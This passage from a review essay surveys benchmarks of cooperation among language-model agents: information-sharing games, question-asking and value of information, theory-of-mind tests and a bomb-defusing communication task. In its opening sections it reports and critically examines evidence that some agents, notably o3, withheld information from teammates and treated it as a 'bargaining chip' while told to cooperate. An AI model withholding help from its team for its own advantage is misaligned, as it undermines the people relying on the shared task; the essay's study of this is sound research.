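
Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. Automating requests nearly tripled its score, to 86.4 per cent, which means its agents were willing and able to answer. Automating replies left the score at about a quarter of the ceiling, because the agents didn't ask for information properly.

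Neither change was enough for GPT-4.1 mini, which had trouble with the tasks themselves. Automating requests helped it more than automating replies, but it still finished less than a third of the possible tasks.

The method is useful because the same low score can have different causes that need different fixes. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) applies a similar method to a game in which an agent pays to find out a fact for someone else. It measures separately whether agents acquire the fact, pass it on and use it.

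Part of the shortfall under automated requests arose after the information had arrived, although Yadav and colleagues attribute all of it to agents that withheld, delayed or altered information. The agents still had to submit their own tasks, and the three models that did worst in this version often failed to do so. By the study's measure, o3 submitted 43 per cent of its ready tasks, o3-mini 61 per cent and GPT-5 mini 71 per cent. With automated replies, all three submitted nearly all of theirs.

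### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes to the original game, in which the agents did everything themselves. The first added a protocol to the prompt: request what you need from those who have it, send what others request, and submit as soon as you can. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece shared, a tenth of a task's value. The third hid the revenue board, the system notices and the agents' notes from earlier rounds. The table gives the number of tasks completed.

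| Model | No change | Protocol | Bonus | Less visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output. The protocol brought DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini to about the level of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is probably near the practical limit. None of these interventions helped Gemini 2.5 Flash much, although automated requests had nearly tripled its score, so telling the model to ask for everything evidently doesn't ensure that it does.

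According to Yadav and colleagues, the protocol helps models that lack competence and the bonus helps models that are unwilling to cooperate. GPT-5 mini doesn't fit this rule. In the automated versions it seemed able to do everything except share, yet it gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. The protocol also includes the line about sending what others request, so it addresses both problems.

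The effect of the bonus is also hard to interpret. The bonus gives a selfish agent a reason to share, but any agent can also infer from it that the designers want pieces to circulate. With the bonus, o3's output nearly tripled, but its response rate rose only from 60 to 69 per cent. The share of ready tasks it submitted rose much more, from 45 to 77 per cent, although the bonus did not reward submitting.

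Hiding information helped six models by varying amounts and did not change Gemini 2.5 Pro's results. Yadav and colleagues suggest that seeing other agents' revenue had encouraged competition. But they removed three things at once, so the improvement may have come from shorter prompts or from losing old notes. Sonnet 4's 15 per cent fall is uncertain because its margin of error was 22 tasks.

### Did the models withhold on purpose?

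The best evidence for deliberate withholding is what o3 wrote. Every agent had to fill in a "private thoughts" field each turn, and Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these entries for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39.3 per cent of o3's entries, compared with 8.1 per cent for GPT-5 mini and none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent wrote that a piece "will be a great bargaining chip". Trading terms made up 27 of every 1,000 words o3 wrote, compared with about one for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

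This attitude would stall a team of ten identical agents. If A and B each have a piece the other needs, and each will send only after it has received, both wait. An agent with a more generous partner could still succeed with this policy, but here every partner follows it too. The agents may talk a great deal in the meantime; o3 used 29 messages per completed task, compared with about 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

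The entries are weaker evidence than they appear. Yadav and colleagues say that agents wrote them before choosing their actions, but in the prompt's examples the entry comes after the list of actions. An entry written after the actions can't have caused them, though it may have influenced later ones, because agents saw their old entries again. Yadav and colleagues accept that such text may rationalise a choice instead of determining it. The search also matched phrases regardless of meaning, so an agent that planned to "leverage" its data to help a colleague would count as uncooperative.

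Even sincere entries may reflect a misunderstanding. The prompt leaves out that agents keep a copy of what they send, and it uses the word "transfer", which could easily suggest that the sender loses the information. One o3 entry that Yadav and colleagues quote as an example of defection reads "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." This is a sensible precaution for an agent that thinks it is giving away its only copy. Such an agent could discover its mistake by sending one piece and seeing it still on its own list, but it has less chance to find out if it holds back.

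The agents' lists of information may have been confusing. Yadav and colleagues print a sample of what an agent sees in round 12. According to its notices, the agent has received the Q2 sales data and the Department 3 budget, both of which it needs, but neither is on its list. The sample may be only a mock-up, but if it came from a real episode, the agents had reason to be unsure what information they held.

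o3-mini is the hardest case for the claim that models withheld on purpose. In the original game it answered 94.6 per cent of requests and completed half of the possible tasks. When the program took over the asking, it completed only 17.2 per cent. If o3-mini was willing to share, more complete requests should have helped it, as they helped five of the other models. If it was unwilling, it should not have answered nearly every request before. Its written thoughts offer no support either, as only 0.1 per cent of them contained talk of withholding or leverage.

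Refusals alone can't easily explain the fall, because o3-mini still answered 76.5 per cent of the automated requests. The program repeated its requests for missing pieces every round, so if agents had ignored them at random, about 94 per cent of the pieces would have arrived within two rounds and most tasks would have been ready by then. Perhaps the agents kept refusing the same few requests, or sent pieces that the other agent had just received from someone else. Perhaps the stream of machine-written requests distracted them from their own tasks. Only o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini did worse with automated requests. All three are OpenAI reasoning models, so they may share some difficulty with this version of the game.

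The response rate is also a poor measure of willingness. When the program answered every request, so that no agent could withhold anything, the recorded rate was still only 74 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 73 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Even the ideal script scored only 85 per cent in a game with 20 agents. The rate can therefore fall below 100 per cent without any refusal, for example because a piece has already arrived from another holder. The study also gives two rates for o3-mini in the original game, 94.6 and 70.5 per cent, with the same number of completed tasks.

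With only five runs per model, some of the results may be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 completed 76 per cent of the maximum number of tasks in episodes of 10 rounds, 46 per cent in 20 and 68 per cent in 30. A stable unwillingness to share would be unlikely to produce such uneven results. The written thoughts also do not all come from the runs used for the main scores, since the o3-mini runs in that analysis averaged 27 tasks instead of 103.

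According to the conference summary of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, many models refused to help. The o3 agents often bargained when they had been told to cooperate, though perhaps because they misread the rules. The evidence is mixed on whether GPT-5 mini deliberately withheld help, and it suggests that o3-mini did not. Two small changes to the prompt would help to settle why the agents behaved this way. One would add a sentence saying that senders keep their copies, and the other would remove only the revenue board.

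### Newer models

All eight models date from 2025, and nobody appears to have rerun the experiment on the stronger models of 2026. The scores therefore can't show how current models would behave, but later studies have tested free sharing in other settings.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a group decision task known as a hidden profile. Four agents discuss two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then vote. Suppose all four know the same two strengths of candidate X, and each also knows one strength of candidate Y that the others don't. Each agent starts out favouring X, although together they know four strengths of Y and only two of X. They can choose correctly only if they share their private facts and take each other's seriously.

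Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes. Groups running on the other Claude models did so in between 17 and 36 per cent, worse than tossing a coin. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time, so the difficulty lay in the discussion rather than the decision. In this test, more capable models did better, contrary to what the title of Yadav and colleagues' study suggests. But it is unclear from the vote whether agents in a failed group left their private facts unsaid or shared them and were ignored. An agent may also leave out a fact because it doesn't recognise its importance, which can't happen when another agent asks for that fact by name.

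In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), every agent in a programming team could message every other. Teams running on Sol, the most capable of three models, wrote more than three times as much text in these messages as teams running on Luna, the least capable. But free messaging didn't raise any team's scores, and it lowered Luna's by 4 to 7 points. Most messages were status reports to a lead agent that received each worker's results anyway, and the workers sent one another less than one message per task. The workers had little need to share information, so the experiment tested whether messages were useful, not whether agents were willing to help.

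Training may be a more lasting remedy than a line in a prompt. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes agents that each see part of a table of ratings and must find the best option together. The training program has the full table, so it can calculate how much a shared fact or a request helps a teammate find the answer, and reward the agent accordingly. After training, the agents shared more private information and made better use of what they received. The method resembles the $1,000 bonus, but it rewards useful facts and changes the model itself.

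## Do agents ask for the facts they lack?

An agent can let its team down by failing to ask for facts it needs, even if it never refuses a request. In the company game, Gemini 2.5 Flash did far better when a program sent its requests for it. Asking had no penalty in that game, so it was always right to ask for every missing piece. When a question uses up a turn, an agent also has to judge whether the answer is worth the turn.

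### What an answer is worth

Suppose a key is equally likely to be behind any of four closed doors, and a partner knows which one. Opening a door takes one turn, and so does asking the partner. An agent that searches without asking needs between 1 and 4 turns, with an average of 2.5, while an agent that asks first always needs 2.

| Doors | Search | Ask, then open | Turns saved by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
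| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The *value of information* is the gain an agent can expect from deciding after it hears the answer instead of before. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace the idea to decision theory of the 1960s and write it, for a question q, as

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

NetVoI(q) = VoI(q) − c

Here b is the agent's current beliefs, and V(b) is the expected result of the best action under those beliefs. The sum runs over the possible answers y, each weighted by its probability, and b_y is what the agent would believe after hearing y. What the agent loses by asking is c. The agent should ask the question with the highest net value, or act at once if no question has a positive net value.

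With n doors, searching takes (n + 1)/2 turns on average, and an agent that knows the answer needs one. The answer therefore saves (n − 1)/2 turns on average, and asking takes one.

Whether an agent should ask depends as much on its beliefs as on the number of doors. If the key has a 70 per cent chance of being behind one of four doors and a 10 per cent chance of being behind each of the others, searching the likeliest door first takes 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 4) = 1.6 turns on average, so asking is a mistake.

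A good test needs cases in which asking is wrong. If every case had four equally likely doors, an agent that always asked would get a perfect score without weighing whether to ask.

Language models can apply the rule if a program leads them through it. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash state their probabilities, imagine each possible answer to a question and estimate the probabilities again. The resulting policy matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), an assistant similarly samples several questions and several actions, then compares the best question with the best action. In both cases the program supplies the comparison, so the results don't show that a model would make it unprompted.

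### Asking, exploring and waiting

The agent at the doors can also wait for its partner to speak, so whether it should ask depends partly on what it expects its partner to volunteer. If the partner is going to announce the key's location this turn anyway, the agent should open a door in the meantime. It finds the key at once a quarter of the time and otherwise on the next turn, for an average of 1.75 turns, compared with 2 if it asks.

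Agents in SymmToM cannot ask questions, so the environment cannot test whether they would. They meet the information-seeking condition by walking up to a likely source and waiting to hear something.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested exploration alone, on a problem much like the doors. One of three boxes contains a prize. The agent can guess at any time or check a box first, but each check multiplies the eventual prize by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The best policy is to guess as soon as the most likely box has a probability above γ, and otherwise to check that box. If γ is 0.8, for example, the agent should guess a box at 90 per cent but check one at 70 per cent.

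Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed the best policy in 23 per cent of 100 games when it didn't have the probabilities and in 94 per cent when it did. The low figure is weak evidence about its reasoning, because no agent can apply the rule without knowing the probabilities. Better evidence comes from games in which the model had the probabilities but couldn't reason in writing before it acted. It followed the best policy in only 20 per cent of them.

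### A logic puzzle split between two players

In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) made asking a separate action with a penalty. Two agents sit on opposite sides of a table with a bin in each corner. Each can reach the middle of the table and the two bins on its own side. They have to put four to six objects into the right bins.

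The clues describe how pairs of objects should be placed, for example that the bear and the car belong in the same row or on the same diagonal. Another clue specifies the bin for one object. Together the clues allow exactly one solution, but each agent gets only some of them and doesn't know which ones the other has. On its turn, an agent can move an object, share a clue, ask about an object or pass. Messages count as moves, and the agents have 30 moves in all.

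The researchers compared four sets of rules. Agents could ask and share freely, share but not ask, ask but share only when asked, or not communicate. The researchers trained small open models separately for each set of rules, using solutions from a planning program, and tested them on 300 new games. The table gives the proportion of games that two copies of Llama 3.1 8B solved.

| Messages allowed | Reasons in writing | No verifier | With verifier |
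|---|---|---|---|
| Ask and share | Yes | 59% | 89% |
| Share only | Yes | 37% | 65% |
| Ask, share when asked | Yes | 57% | 83% |
| None | Yes | 38% | 54% |
| Ask and share | No | 27% | 53% |
| None | No | 85% | 94% |

The *verifier* is a program that checks an agent's four proposed moves and picks the first valid one. It rejects moves that break the physical rules, messages that repeat known clues, and placements that conflict with what the agent could deduce. If A and B belong in the same row, and so do B and C, the verifier infers that A and C do too.

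This last check accounts for most of the improvement. When agents could ask and share freely, success rose from 59 per cent to 66 per cent if only the physical rules were checked, or to 65 per cent if only the messages were. The full verifier raised it to 89 per cent, but it does part of the agent's reasoning, so the gain is not evidence that the agents got better at asking or sharing.

Agents that could ask did much better than agents that could only share. Peng and colleagues explain that agents can get the clue they lack by asking for it, while unprompted sharing often repeats information. In the share-only games, 79 per cent of shared clues were redundant, compared with under 1 per cent when agents shared only on request.

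Agents that could both ask and share rarely asked. The published error rates imply that, without the verifier, these agents asked about 150 questions in 6,704 moves and shared nearly 1,600 clues. About one in seven questions concerned an object whose location the agent already knew, and about one in eight got no answer. The agents asked so few questions that their advantage over share-only agents may come partly from differences in the training examples.

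The silent agents in the last row did best of all because the game rejects wrong placements, so agents can find the right bin by guessing in only a few moves. If an object could belong in any of the four bins, its holder tries its own two bins, then puts the object in the middle for the partner to try the other two. This takes 1, 2, 4 or 5 moves, or 3 on average. If both players knew the right bin, they would need 1 or 2 moves, or 1.5 on average, so knowing the bin saves 1.5 moves. A question and its answer take two moves, which is more than they save, but an unprompted message takes only one and is faster than guessing.

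This estimate treats the object in isolation. In the real puzzle, one clue can help place several objects, which makes a question worth more. Still, Peng and colleagues found that unprompted sharing often gave the shortest solutions. They added slightly longer solutions to the training data so the agents would see enough questions.

Pairs whose agents followed different rules generally did worse. When one agent could only share and the other could share only when asked, they solved 41 per cent of games even with the verifier. The first agent couldn't ask for the second one's clues, and the second couldn't offer them without being asked.

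In one study, 30 people each played with all four kinds of agent. They needed about as many moves with silent agents as with those that could ask and share, but found the silent ones more confusing. In an earlier round with 12 people, the silent agents were slower.

Asking is a separate action, so the researchers can count questions, and they can detect much of the guessing from refused placements. Waiting is harder to detect because an agent that passes may be waiting for a clue or may have nothing useful to do. The small models learned from a planning program when to ask, so their behaviour doesn't show what a language model would do by default.

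### AsymPuzl: when telling everything is enough

In AsymPuzl, an agent doesn't need to ask questions if its partner tells it everything. One agent, Alice, sees which shape belongs in each position but not the colours, while the other, Bob, sees the colour of each shape but not the positions. Each fills in its own copy of the puzzle, and both copies have to be right.

Suppose Alice knows that the order is square, circle, triangle, and Bob knows that the circle is green, the triangle red and the square blue. Alice sends Bob the order, which lets him finish his copy of the puzzle. Bob replies with the colours, and Alice finishes hers in the second turn. Two such messages are enough for a puzzle of any size, and there is no penalty for sending them.

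GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 usually did this and solved every puzzle, even those with 20 pieces. Weaker models tended to send one fact at a time. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 11B often ignored each other's messages and solved none of the two-agent puzzles, although each solved at least 80 per cent when a single agent had all the facts.

Some weaker models did ask, but badly. In a sample exchange from Cadet and colleagues, Bob asks Alice to confirm the order of the shapes and lists them in the random order of his own clues. Alice, who has the true order, mistakes his question for an answer, thanks him for confirming the order, and asks for the colours. In another exchange, between two instances of GPT-4o, Alice assumes that Bob can see her copy, and he sends her an order he cannot know.

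The researchers also varied the feedback agents received after each turn. The table shows the percentage of 30 five-piece puzzles that three mid-range models solved within ten turns.

| Feedback to each agent | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 43 | 67 |
| Whether its own copy is right | 93 | 47 | 73 |
| Which of its own positions are wrong | 100 | 63 | 87 |
| Whether each copy is right | 90 | 80 | 83 |
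| Which positions are wrong in both copies | 97 | 57 | 37 |

Claude 3.5 did much worse when agents received detailed feedback on both copies. Cadet and colleagues suggest that this feedback overloaded the agents with information they couldn't interpret. For example, Alice learns that positions 2 and 4 of Bob's copy are wrong, but she can't see what he put there. She might then change her own positions 2 and 4, which may have been right. The evidence of harm is clear only for Claude 3.5. GPT-4o also did worse, but the drop could be due to chance, and gpt-oss-120b did slightly better with the extra detail.

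Detailed feedback on an agent's own copy has a different drawback as a test, because the agent can use it to work out the answer alone. Bob knows all five pairs and lacks only their order. If he shifts every pair by one position each turn and notes which positions are wrong, he will know the full order after four tries at most. He could finish within the ten turns without reading Alice's messages. Higher scores with this feedback may therefore reflect trial and error as well as better communication.

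Without feedback, AsymPuzl tests whether agents exchange what they know, but not whether they recognise when to ask, because an agent whose partner sends everything can succeed by waiting. Early in the work, some agents shared nothing, perhaps because they assumed their partner could see their actions. The researchers then added a line to the prompt saying the partner couldn't.

### Joint decisions

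A team can also exchange its facts successfully and still choose badly. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 planning problems. In two thirds of them, two agents design a menu. Each knows the stock of about half the ingredients and has part of the information about the guests' tastes. In the rest, three agents divide ten jobs among themselves. Each knows its own resources and sees part of a shared pool, such as 80 units of a 200-unit budget, so the agents must add up their amounts.

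The agents talk for up to six rounds. The score is a percentage of the best possible result, and a plan that uses more than is available scores zero.

On the menu problems that gave guests' tastes as numbers, GPT-5.1 scored almost as well when the facts were divided among a team (96) as when a single agent had them all (97). GPT-4.1 mini fell from 95 with a single agent to 12 with a team. When the agents had to infer tastes from written descriptions of the guests, GPT-5.1's score also fell, from 91 to 56, mainly because 40 per cent of its teams' menus were invalid.

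For four models on the job problems, the researchers added a third comparison, a team in which every agent had all the facts. The maze study lacked this control.

| Model | Team, facts divided | One agent, all facts | Team, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80 | 92 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53 | 80 | 88 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60 | 59 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50 | 41 | 55 |

The third column shows that dividing the facts lowered the GLM-4.7 team's score by about 19 points. This loss doesn't appear in the first two columns because the benefits of discussion offset it. A single agent sometimes makes mistakes that a partner might catch. In one case, a single agent calculated that three jobs would take a worker seven hours when only six were available, and assigned them anyway.

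A low score doesn't show that the agents failed to ask for facts. In another version of the task, the agents could use a program that computes the best plan from their own estimate of everyone's resources. For GPT-5.1, the program's last plans would have scored 97 on average, so the agents had most of the facts they needed. The teams scored 76 because they never adopted the program's plan exactly.

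The agents could ask, answer or volunteer facts in the same free conversation, and Wang and colleagues didn't count the questions, so the test measures the effect of the whole exchange. The models also ran with their internal reasoning switched off, which probably lowered the scores.

### Questions that change nothing

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether agents can tell useful questions from useless ones. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks in which the agent questions a person instead of a partner agent. In most tests, a language model calibrated on 79 sessions with real people played this person.

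In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles from incomplete records. Vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, a fact that Tang and colleagues call a *twin* of the first because it has the same form but doesn't affect the best plan. The agent can question a person, who answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing.

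Tang and colleagues tested four models from 2026. One asked almost no questions. The other three learned 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of the twins before submitting their first plan. This small preference for the facts that mattered disappeared on the larger tasks.

The comparison is stricter on the models than it appears. Tang and colleagues measure how much the actual fact matters, but the value of a question depends on all the answers it might get. An agent can't know beforehand that vehicle 2's deadline won't affect the plan. If the deadline had been 9:00, the plan might have had to change, so a sensible agent could well ask about both vehicles.

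The first plans are stronger evidence that the models asked too little. Between 58 and 98 per cent of these plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5 to 28 per cent when the models had all the facts from the start. The models had been told that their first plan would count, and the person could send up to 15 replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the four, asked about eight questions per task. GLM-5.3 Flash asked fewer than one, and nearly all its first plans failed.

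## Do agents act on what their partners know and can perceive?

Recent language models usually answer correctly when asked who knows what. When they work in teams, however, they still speak to partners who cannot hear and name colours to partners who cannot see, even though their instructions state these limits.

A model can also correctly predict where a character will look without tracking the beliefs that make the answer correct, as *OmniToM* (2026) points out. The gridworld videos in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* show how this happens.

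### An open door and a closed door

The videos adapt the Sally-Anne test to a 10-by-7 grid with a corridor and three coloured rooms. In one story, a white agent enters the red room and closes the door while a yellow agent watches from the corridor. After yellow goes into the green room, white moves from the red room to the purple one. The model has to identify where yellow thinks white is.

Where yellow thinks white is depends on whether yellow left its door open. If it did, yellow saw white move from the red room to the purple room and thinks white is there. If yellow closed the door, it still thinks white is in the red room. Every story comes in both versions, and a model that guesses at random gets both right a quarter of the time.

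| Who answered | Input | Open door | Closed door | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Video and text | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | Video and text | 6.2% | 100% | 6.2% |
| Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro | Video and text | 16.8% | 100% | 16.8% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | Text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Text | 84.4% | 100% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Text | 0% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-4o answered "red" almost regardless of whether the door was open or closed, so it would look as good as a person if tested only on the closed-door stories. These models had probably learned how false-belief stories usually end and applied that pattern to the open-door stories, which only resemble them. Llama 3.3 70B got every open-door story wrong, even though the written version states that yellow can see everything outside its room.

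The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two small models, and some of these could detect whether a statement matched yellow's view of events. Pushing the activity in the direction the classifiers had found raised LLaVA-NeXT-Video's share of correct story pairs from 0.8 to 22 per cent, and Qwen2-VL's from 23.6 to 31.2 per cent. This suggests that a model can contain information about another agent's view that it fails to use in its answers. But LLaVA-NeXT-Video's 22 per cent is still worse than guessing. For the closed-door stories, the classifiers also learned by comparing yellow's restricted video with the full one, so they may partly have learned to detect which video the model was given.

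### Who heard what in a conversation

The models in those tests date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones do better on similar questions. In 2023, Kim and colleagues published FANToM, a set of written conversations that people join and leave. People who join late miss part of the conversation, and the model has to work out what they know. Under the strictest score, a model passes a set of questions only if it answers all of them correctly in every format. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, scored 12.3 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent for people.

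Lukas Frei reran a fifth of the benchmark in 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60 per cent. The models did better when they could choose between two stated beliefs than when they had to list everyone who knew a fact. People did about equally well at both, which suggests they worked from one consistent understanding of the conversation.

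The models both overestimated and underestimated what people knew. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that Nathaniel had heard Josue describe volunteering in Ecuador, although Nathaniel arrived after Josue had described it. In another, GPT-5.5 left someone off a list of people who knew a fact because he had never said he knew it, although he had been present when the others discussed it.

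The remaining 20-point gap is approximate because Frei used a language model to grade the answers, while the human score comes from the original study, which graded by matching text. Some of the official answers are also debatable. In one conversation, Collin tells Elena about a family tradition, Elena leaves, and Collin later greets a newcomer called Nina as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes Nina doesn't know about the tradition. A model answered that he believes she does, because he has mistaken her for Elena. Frei agrees that such cases have competing explanations and suggests tests should also examine the reasoning behind an answer.

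### Choosing the same word

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) has models make a decision instead of answering a question. Two copies of a model each get a profession and a list of four words, and they win if they pick the same word without communicating. For example, a tailor and a surgeon might get *bicycle*, *scalpel*, *fabric* and *stitches*. Each player learns from the prompt exactly what the other knows.

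| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | It fits both professions |
| The tailor knows about the surgeon, but not the reverse | scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, so the tailor should adapt |
| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | It favours neither profession |

Fourteen models played 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. Most of the other models missed it in more than half of the games even when both players knew, and they found it in only 20 to 30 per cent of games when one did. (Two players choosing at random would both land on the expected word in one game out of 16.)

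In the one-sided games, the tailor's usual mistake was to pick *fabric* or *stitches*, as if the surgeon knew its partner was a tailor. One tailor wrote that the surgeon "knows I'm a tailor", though the prompt explicitly ruled this out. When neither player knew anything about the other, nearly every model failed unless instructed to consider what the other player knew. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction.

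In many lost games, the model's written reasoning correctly described what both players knew, but the model still chose the wrong word. This is direct evidence that a model can represent its partner's knowledge correctly and fail to act on it. However, a language model labelled the reasoning, and Rocca and colleagues have not yet measured how well its labels agree with people's.

That judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had also written the professions and word lists. Its high score is hard to interpret because a model probably recognizes its own associations easily. It was also the only large frontier model in the test. Most of the others were open models with 1 to 31 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about other leading models.

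The expected word isn't always the only sensible one. Two players who know nothing about each other could reasonably settle on *stitches*, because it is related to both *scalpel* and *fabric*. They would win the game, but the match would count as accidental in the study. Nobody has yet measured how people play.

Newer models don't always do better on interactive tests like these. In *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2026), based on a word game, recent reasoning models did significantly worse than older models on tasks adapted from psychology experiments.

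### Three agents and a bomb

The tailor and the surgeon can't exchange messages, so their game can't show whether agents adapt what they say to the listener. *Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) tests this with a team that has to defuse a bomb, using puzzles from the video game *BOMBANANA!* There is no grid, but the agents have private information, and a message only reaches a partner that can hear or see it.

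| Agent | What it has | Who hears its speech | Who sees its gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf | A view of the bomb | Mute, Blind | Mute |
| Mute | The manual | (cannot speak) | Deaf |
| Blind | The cutters, and a sense of touch | Mute | Deaf, Mute |

The role names refer only to restrictions in the software. The gestures are 42 hand symbols with no set meanings. Every agent is told in its prompt who can see, hear and touch what.

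Suppose the bomb's light is green, the manual says to cut the red wire when the light is green, and the red wire is the third one. The team can solve this in four steps:

1. Deaf says aloud that the light is green and lists the colour of each wire. Deaf also proposes a code in which the number of raised fingers gives the wire's position.
2. Mute hears this, finds the red wire in the manual and raises three fingers.
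3. Deaf sees the gesture and tells Blind to cut wire 3.
4. Blind cuts it.

Each message has to suit its listener. "Cut the red wire" would be true but useless to Blind, who can't see colours. Mute knows the answer but can't tell Blind in words, so Deaf has to pass it on. Deaf also has to propose the code, because Mute can't explain one and Deaf wouldn't hear one proposed by Blind.

In *GPTNT*, a similar test by Parekh and colleagues (2026), one agent handles the bomb and the other has the instructions, so an answer never needs to go through a third agent.

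Each agent gets one turn per round, in an order fixed for the episode. The four steps take two rounds if Deaf's turn comes before Blind's and three if it comes after. The simplest bombs allow eight rounds, which leaves time to recover from a misunderstanding.

### How teams invented codes

The most common code had one symbol per wire, as in the example, but some teams tried something more ambitious. In one episode, three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra had to cut three wires, which the manual named by colour in a single sentence. Mute spelled out GREEN ORANGE BLUE in Morse in its first message, using 50 gestures. Deaf recognised the Morse, worked out the positions of the three wires and told Blind, and the team finished in three rounds. The agents had never agreed to use Morse, but they all already knew it.

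Another team of the same model failed because only Mute knew the code. Mute gave each colour a number and sent the manual's whole table in 21 correct gestures, but it had written down the numbering only in its own reasoning, which no other agent can read. Deaf assumed that the gestures stood for letters, read the word THE, and spent the remaining rounds asking for more letters. Like the tailor who chose *fabric*, Mute relied on something that its partner had no way to know.

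Simple codes could fail too. In one team, Deaf proposed one wire per round and Mute answered yes or no. Every message got through, but the team ran out of rounds on a bomb with five wires.

### Seven kinds of bomb

Li and colleagues designed seven families of puzzles, each adding a different difficulty to the basic exchange. The success rates below are averages over the seven models they tested, calculated from the published results for 24 variants.

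| Family | Ability | Difficulty | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Relaying a fact | The light, sometimes with a number, determines the wire | 65% |
| Carving | Describing | The manual refers to a mark that has no name | 45% |
| Flashing Light | Timing | The light changes while messages are on their way | 26% |
| Flashback | Memory | Agents must count flashes but can reread only the last three rounds | 29% |
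| Shuffle Wires | Noticing outdated facts | The wires change places after a cut | 71% |
| Haystack | Selecting | One sentence matters and nearly everything else is noise | 45% |
| Bait | Discipline | Text on the bomb contradicts the manual | 65% |

Flashing Light was the hardest family. Suppose the light moves from red to green to blue, changing every round, and Deaf reports that it is red. If the cut will happen in the next round, Mute should look up green. Teams often looked up the reported colour instead, and 107 of the 232 losses in this family included a cut made after the answer it relied on was out of date.

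Shuffle Wires poses a problem similar to that of outdated knowledge in SymmToM, but teams handled it well. Unlike an agent in SymmToM, Deaf can see what has changed at the start of every round, so the team only has to look again.

Success in Carving depended on who could perceive the mark. Teams succeeded in 35 per cent of episodes when only Blind could feel it and in 56 per cent when Deaf could see it, although the second version also required pressing a key. In Bait, a sign forbidding the necessary cut reduced success more than an invitation to press a fatal button did, to 49 per cent compared with just over 70 per cent.

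A code that works once tends to keep working. Teams defused the simplest Base bomb, which needs one cut, 79 per cent of the time. If every cut carried the same independent risk, they would have defused a five-cut bomb 31 per cent of the time (0.79⁵). Their actual rate was 52 per cent, even though the five-cut bomb had more wires and a larger manual.

### Alone and as a team

Seven models each played 216 episodes, only with copies of themselves. Teams defused 49 per cent of the bombs. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 86 per cent, and Qwen 3.8 Flash did worst, with 20 per cent.

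GPT-5.6 Luna also played alone, with all the information and abilities that the team had to share, and defused 90 per cent of the bombs, compared with 41 per cent as a team. As in the maze, this shows that the puzzles themselves were mostly not too hard for the model.

However, part of the difference has little to do with understanding partners. A single agent can look at the bomb, check the manual and cut without waiting for messages, which saves rounds on every bomb and probably removes much of the difficulty of Flashing Light.

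The gap disappeared on the easier Flashback bombs and on the hardest Shuffle Wires bomb. On the Flashback bombs, Luna's teams succeeded in only 8 of 18 episodes, but the single agent did no better. The single agent sometimes cut before the flashes had ended and sometimes counted from a history that no longer included the first flashes. An agent can avoid losing count by restating the running count every round. Luna didn't do this reliably on its own, so its teams' low score is evidence of poor memory rather than poor teamwork.

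The gap closed for a different reason on the Shuffle Wires bomb, where Luna's teams did unusually well and won seven of nine episodes. The bomb takes four cuts, and a team can reuse its code for each. With so few episodes, though, the result may be partly luck.

### Why teams lost

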